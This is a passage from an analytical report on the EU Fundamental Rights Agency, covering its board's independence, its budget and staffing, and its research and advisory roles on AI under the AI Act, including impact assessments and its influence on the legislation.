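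### The objection that governments dominate the board

When the Council created FRA, Statewatch objected in *EU* that governments would dominate the Management Board because each would name a member. Statewatch considered this contrary to the UN's Paris Principles, under which government representatives may take part in deliberations only as advisers. The objection matters more now that the board, instead of the Council, decides what FRA works on.

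Governments appoint 27 of the 30 members, but the Founding Regulation defines those members as independent persons, not government representatives. Like the other members, they must act in the public interest and publish a statement of their interests. A government cannot dismiss its appointee over a vote, nor offer an immediate second term as a reward. The 2022 revision slightly weakened the limit on second terms by allowing former members to return after a break.

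The main weakness is how governments choose the board members. The Director and the Scientific Committee must be chosen through an open selection procedure, but the Founding Regulation doesn't require one for state appointees. A government may choose someone from its national human rights institution, but it may also choose a senior figure from another public body whose career depends on that government. If the board finds that a member has lost independence, the government that appointed the member names the replacement.

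Statewatch's argument applies most directly to the Commission. The Commission's two board members represent a public authority that FRA advises, and they have full votes. The Commission can decide little with two votes out of 30, but it also has a seat on the Executive Board and controls the shortlist for Director. The Paris Principles were written for national institutions, so they do not bind FRA directly, but the Council cited them in recital 20 as a guide to the board's composition.

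Statewatch was right that governments have great influence over who sits on the board, but it went too far in treating the appointees as government representatives. In practice, the board's independence depends largely on whom each government appoints.

### Money and staff

FRA planned a budget of €27.2 million for 2026. About €18.2 million pays for staff and €3.4 million for buildings, IT and other administrative costs. That leaves €5.6 million, or 20.5%, for operations such as surveys and research. The operational share was 54% in 2007 and 30% in 2021.

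The agency had 106 posts in 2025, 72 for temporary agents and 34 for contract agents. Four were vacant at the end of the year, according to FRA. It asked for more posts in 2026, but the Parliament and the Council refused.

Almost all of FRA's money comes from the EU. Of the €26.6 million originally budgeted for 2025, €26.1 million was an EU subsidy and €583,000 came from non-EU countries. The Commission proposes the amount of the subsidy, and the Parliament and the Council approve it, along with the number of permanent and temporary posts. FRA's board adopts the agency's budget, which becomes final only after the EU has adopted its general budget.

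This means the institutions FRA advises could weaken it without interfering in any particular report. The EU's long-term budget gives FRA a steady increase of 2% a year, so they do not appear to have cut its money as punishment. But from 2021 to 2025 its budget rose by 9.66% while prices in the EU rose by about 26%. Because salaries and rent take up most of the budget, the shortfall has fallen mainly on research. FRA also complains that it is the only EU agency in justice and home affairs to have received no extra posts for new tasks, while Frontex received 242 in 2025 alone.

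FRA has an obvious interest in making this case. Molnar (2026), a senior legal researcher at the agency, also lists limited money and staff among the constraints on its impact. But the Parliament, which helps set the budget, similarly warned in May 2023 that FRA could not carry out all its tasks without adequate resources.

The shortage also affects FRA's choice of subjects. When a new law gives the agency a task but no money, FRA must take staff and funds from other work, often research it had planned itself. It has already dropped some projects and turned down requests from other EU bodies.

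FRA's extra funding is often tied to a particular subject. In 2024 the EU gave it €1.4 million for its survey of Roma. In 2025 FRA signed an agreement worth up to €6.8 million with the office that manages the EEA and Norway Grants, a fund financed by Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That money supports work on good governance, democracy and human rights, with a particular focus on Roma inclusion in the national programmes that FRA helps to run. FRA would probably want to cover these subjects anyway, but it expects to need additional funding for every large survey in future, so its funders will have more influence over which groups it surveys.

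## How digital technology and AI became a priority

FRA's work on artificial intelligence grew out of a broader theme that the Council had allowed it to study since 2008. About ten years later, before the EU had any law on AI, the agency began to choose algorithms and AI as research subjects. The EU's 2024 AI Act then gave FRA a formal advisory role. This role is a legal duty, so FRA cannot drop it as it could a research project it had chosen.

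### From privacy to algorithms

On 28 February 2008, the Council adopted its first five-year list of themes for FRA, which included "information society and, in particular, respect for private life and protection of personal data". According to FRA, the lists for 2013–2017 and 2018–2022 included the same theme. The Council of the European Union set the last list in *Decision 2017/2269* (2017), of 7 December 2017. None of the lists mentioned AI, but the words "in particular" allowed FRA to work on digital subjects beyond privacy.

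FRA's early work on digital technology was mostly about data protection. It studied the national data protection authorities and the remedies for people whose data had been misused, and wrote a handbook on European data protection law with the Council of Europe.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that American and British intelligence services were collecting communications data on a huge scale. FRA's work on surveillance began in March 2014, when the European Parliament asked it to research how surveillance affected fundamental rights. In 2015 FRA published a comparison of the laws on intelligence services in all 28 member states. A second report in 2017 added interviews with more than 70 people in seven countries.

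Both subjects led the agency towards algorithms. An intelligence service that gathers millions of messages needs software to select which ones its analysts read, and a welfare office with large files on claimants can use software to decide whom to investigate. Data protection law mainly controls how organisations collect and use personal data, so an organisation may follow it and still treat some groups worse than others, for instance because it trained its software on biased past decisions.

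FRA took up this problem in 2018 in a short paper on big data and discrimination. This is the first AI publication that appears in van der Have's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a presentation of the agency's research. The paper explained that removing ethnicity from a dataset doesn't necessarily prevent ethnic discrimination, because other details, such as a person's neighbourhood, can stand in for ethnicity.

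FRA then published two papers in 2019. In one, on data quality, it warned that data from the internet, for example, leave out people who are rarely online. The other examined police use of facial recognition. Even a system that wrongly matches only one face in a thousand will flag about 100 innocent people a day if it scans everyone in a station with 100,000 daily passengers. According to Pollicino and Monti, FRA called for a strict legal basis, tests of necessity and proportionality, and independent oversight.

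FRA made these choices as the EU institutions were also turning to the subject. The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits fully automated decisions about people, began to apply the following month. FRA therefore turned to AI before the AI Act, but it was also following the EU's political agenda.

### The main reports

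For *Getting the Future Right* (2020), FRA interviewed 91 people in public administrations and companies in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, as well as ten experts. The interviews covered social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. The people using AI knew about the risks to privacy and, to some extent, about discrimination, but had little awareness of other rights. FRA also found that people often struggled to understand or challenge decisions officials made with the help of AI.

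For *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), FRA simulated a predictive policing system and showed how a feedback loop can develop in which officers patrol where the software sends them and record more crime there, which leads the software to send them back. FRA also trained software to detect offensive speech in English, German and Italian, and found that it could give high offensiveness scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "Muslim" or "Jew". The experiments show how bias can arise, but they did not measure how common it is in the systems that police forces and online platforms use.

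FRA's largest recent study of AI is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 December 2025. It covers systems that the AI Act may classify as high-risk, a category that carries special duties and includes many uses in recruitment, schools, policing and asylum. The Act calls those who develop an AI system and put it on the market "providers", and those who use it in their work "deployers".

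FRA held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and 12 with experts such as academics and campaigners. Ten interviews concerned asylum, nine public benefits, seven employment, six education and six law enforcement. FRA also sought the views of 18 members of the public.

None of the providers or deployers assessed the risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to catch errors, although people who supervise software may trust its output too much.

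FRA conducted too few interviews to say what share of European organisations assess AI properly, or to compare countries or sectors. It spoke to only three providers and deployers in law enforcement, for example. FRA had trouble finding organisations that would take part. It promised participants anonymity, so outsiders cannot check their accounts.

The sample is more useful for showing how problems arise. In a few cases, people discussing the same system disagreed over whether it was high-risk, which is enough to show that the Act's categories can confuse people who work with them. The absence of structured assessments is also significant, because organisations that agree to discuss their AI with a human rights agency are probably not the most careless ones. But the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the duty to assess applied, so the lack of assessments does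 not mean that anyone broke the law.

FRA reports that awareness of discrimination has grown since its 2020 study. The evidence for this is weak, because only the Netherlands and Spain were in both studies and the two studies covered largely different areas of use.

In the report, FRA also says it wants authorities applying the AI Act to read the definition of an AI system broadly, to include simpler techniques such as logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating how likely an outcome is. A simple model that decides who gets a benefit can harm people as much as a complex one.

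FRA also wants a narrow reading of Article 6(3), the "filter" that lets a provider treat a system in a high-risk area as not high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a "preparatory task". FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparation, but if the software gets the country wrong and the caseworker does not notice, the person could lose protection. Providers apply the filter themselves and must register that they have done so, but the Act limits how much of this information the public can see for policing, migration and asylum. If providers interpret the filter too broadly, FRA wants the Commission to consider deleting some of the filter's conditions, as the Act allows.

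### The AI programme and its budget

In its programming document for 2026–2028, FRA names digital technology and AI among the subjects where it expects to have the greatest influence. One of its 12 work areas is "Data, Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation". The 2026 plan gives this area €510,000 for the following projects:

| Project | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|
| New research on high-risk and prohibited uses of AI | €300,000 |
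| Advice on rights-compliant AI and impact assessments | €50,000 |
| Handbook on cybercrime and fundamental rights, with the Council of Europe | €50,000 |
| Study of the risks in collecting social media data, with guidance for researchers | €50,000 |
| Contributions to data protection conferences and events | €20,000 |
| Report on data protection in law enforcement | €15,000 |
| Report on the moderation of online content | €15,000 |
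| Work in the AI Act's advisory forum | €10,000 |

Some projects have no separate budget, such as publishing FRA's research on how police use remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. The plan also lists a study of illegal and harmful online content that affects children and young adults.

The €510,000 is about 9% of FRA's planned operational budget for 2026. It excludes salaries, so it understates the cost of work that staff do themselves, such as giving advice. FRA plans to spend €738,000 on migration, asylum and borders. AI is therefore one of several priorities and has not displaced FRA's older subjects. FRA has since published a first amendment to the programming document, so the amounts may have changed.

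Some of FRA's AI research falls under other work areas, such as migration and justice. In 2025 FRA began collecting data on how authorities use AI in decisions on asylum and residence permits. The migration budget for 2026 includes €5,000 for advice based on the results and on FRA's existing guidance. Also in 2025, FRA published a study of 31 digital tools in the justice systems of seven member states, some of which used AI to transcribe hearings or remove names from judgments.

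FRA's Director presented much of this work in Venice on 20 April 2026. Rautio (2026), in *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026*, warned that human review may not be enough if a system is inherently flawed, as with recruitment software that favours men. She also pointed out that many of the national bodies that will help oversee AI, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, have received no extra money or staff for the task. FRA planned to bring many of them together in Vienna that autumn.

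A shortage of money and staff also limits FRA's work on AI. The agency plans to assess high-risk AI regularly only if it gets more of both, and it expects to turn down more requests on AI after 2027 if it gets no new posts.

### FRA's roles under the AI Act

The AI Act gives FRA a permanent seat on an advisory forum that provides expertise to the Commission and to the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. The other permanent members are the EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations, according to the European Commission's *Article 67*. FRA is therefore the only permanent member whose main job is to protect fundamental rights.

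The forum first met online on 19 June 2026 (FRA, 2026). The Commission chose 174 of its 179 members from more than 700 applicants in business, universities and civil society, for two-year terms. FRA has a permanent seat. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, and it may write opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. FRA also attends some meetings of the AI Board as an observer.

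FRA has also helped with the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 of the Act requires from certain deployers before they start using a high-risk system. They are mainly public authorities and private organisations that provide public services, along with some banks and insurers. A deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
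- what specific harm those people might suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Article 27 requires the AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, to develop a template for these assessments. The article gives FRA no role, so the agency helps through cooperation rather than legal duty. The AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also asked deployers to volunteer to test the draft on one of their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the authority that supervises them. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

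FRA had asked for a template that covers at least privacy, equality and access to an effective remedy, with guidance and examples for each high-risk area. The model in van der Have's presentation also has a final step in which the deployer asks whether using the system is necessary and proportionate. Article 27 does not list that question, and the Commission's draft follows the article's structure. A deployer could therefore describe every risk carefully without asking whether it should use the system at all.

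FRA has also signed an agreement with two of the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, that lets it contribute to the committee writing technical standards for the AI Act. If a provider follows standards that the EU has officially recognised, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards will therefore largely determine how companies manage risks to fundamental rights in practice.

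### Advice on the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

It is unclear whether any EU institution asked FRA for a formal opinion on the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. In its programming document, FRA mentions requests for opinions on airline passenger records and terrorist content online, but none on AI. These are only examples, so FRA may have received a request on AI that it did not mention.

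FRA commented on the AI bill while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating it. In its annual report for 2022 it asked them to make the risk categories clear and to back up self-assessment with independent oversight. In 2023 it warned them against a narrow definition of AI. FRA may publish on a Commission proposal only on request, so these comments fit poorly with that rule unless an institution had asked for them. But they were short recommendations in reports on many subjects, not a detailed assessment of the bill.

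FRA was more careful with the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act. Again, there is no clear evidence that an institution requested an opinion. FRA (2025) published its study of high-risk AI two weeks after the proposal and said that the findings did not directly address it, because the report was finished before the package came out. In the foreword, the Director nevertheless mentioned the package and warned that changes to the AI Act "should not jeopardise fundamental rights protection".

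The Parliament and the Council agreed on the changes to the AI Act on 7 May 2026 (Eunews, 2026). Until then, the rules on high-risk AI had been due to apply from August 2026. FRA had also planned a paper for 2026 on possible reforms of the GDPR, but left open whether to publish it or keep it for internal use.

### How much FRA influenced the AI Act

Pollicino and Monti conclude that FRA contributed to the Act "indirectly but substantively". They compare the agency's reports with the final law and find five similarities: the emphasis on fundamental rights, the strict treatment of biometric identification, the grading of systems by risk, the impact assessment and the requirement for human oversight.

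Pollicino and Monti also searched the legislative records for mentions of FRA. The Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 AI Act proposal cited *Getting the Future Right* and named FRA among those who wanted stronger checks on rights risks. The Parliament's research service used FRA's work too, but speakers in the Parliament's plenary debates on the Act hardly mentioned the agency. They infer that FRA helped to define the problem before the political debate began.

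This is plausible, and the Commission's citation shows that FRA's report was part of the evidence behind the proposal. But similar ideas do not prove influence, because an expert group that the Commission had set up recommended both human oversight and fundamental rights impact assessments in April 2019, more than a year before FRA's main report on AI. Pollicino and Monti also cite FRA's 2025 report when they discuss the impact assessment, but that report came out after the Act had become law.

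Pollicino and Monti call the impact assessment one of the clearest signs of FRA's influence, but the Commission's 2021 proposal did not require deployers to carry one out. The Parliament added the duty in 2023. FRA's staff may have persuaded members of the Parliament or their advisers in private, or the idea may have come from campaigners and academics who were asking for the same thing. Pollicino and Monti used public documents and did no interviews, so their method could underestimate FRA's influence in private meetings and overestimate it where several groups made the same proposal. They acknowledge that FRA may also exert informal influence through consultations.

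Article 67 of the AI Act names FRA as a permanent member of the advisory forum, so it is incorrect to say that the Act does not explicitly mention the agency. The article shows that the legislators wanted FRA's advice on applying the Act, but it does not show that FRA's earlier research had shaped the other provisions.
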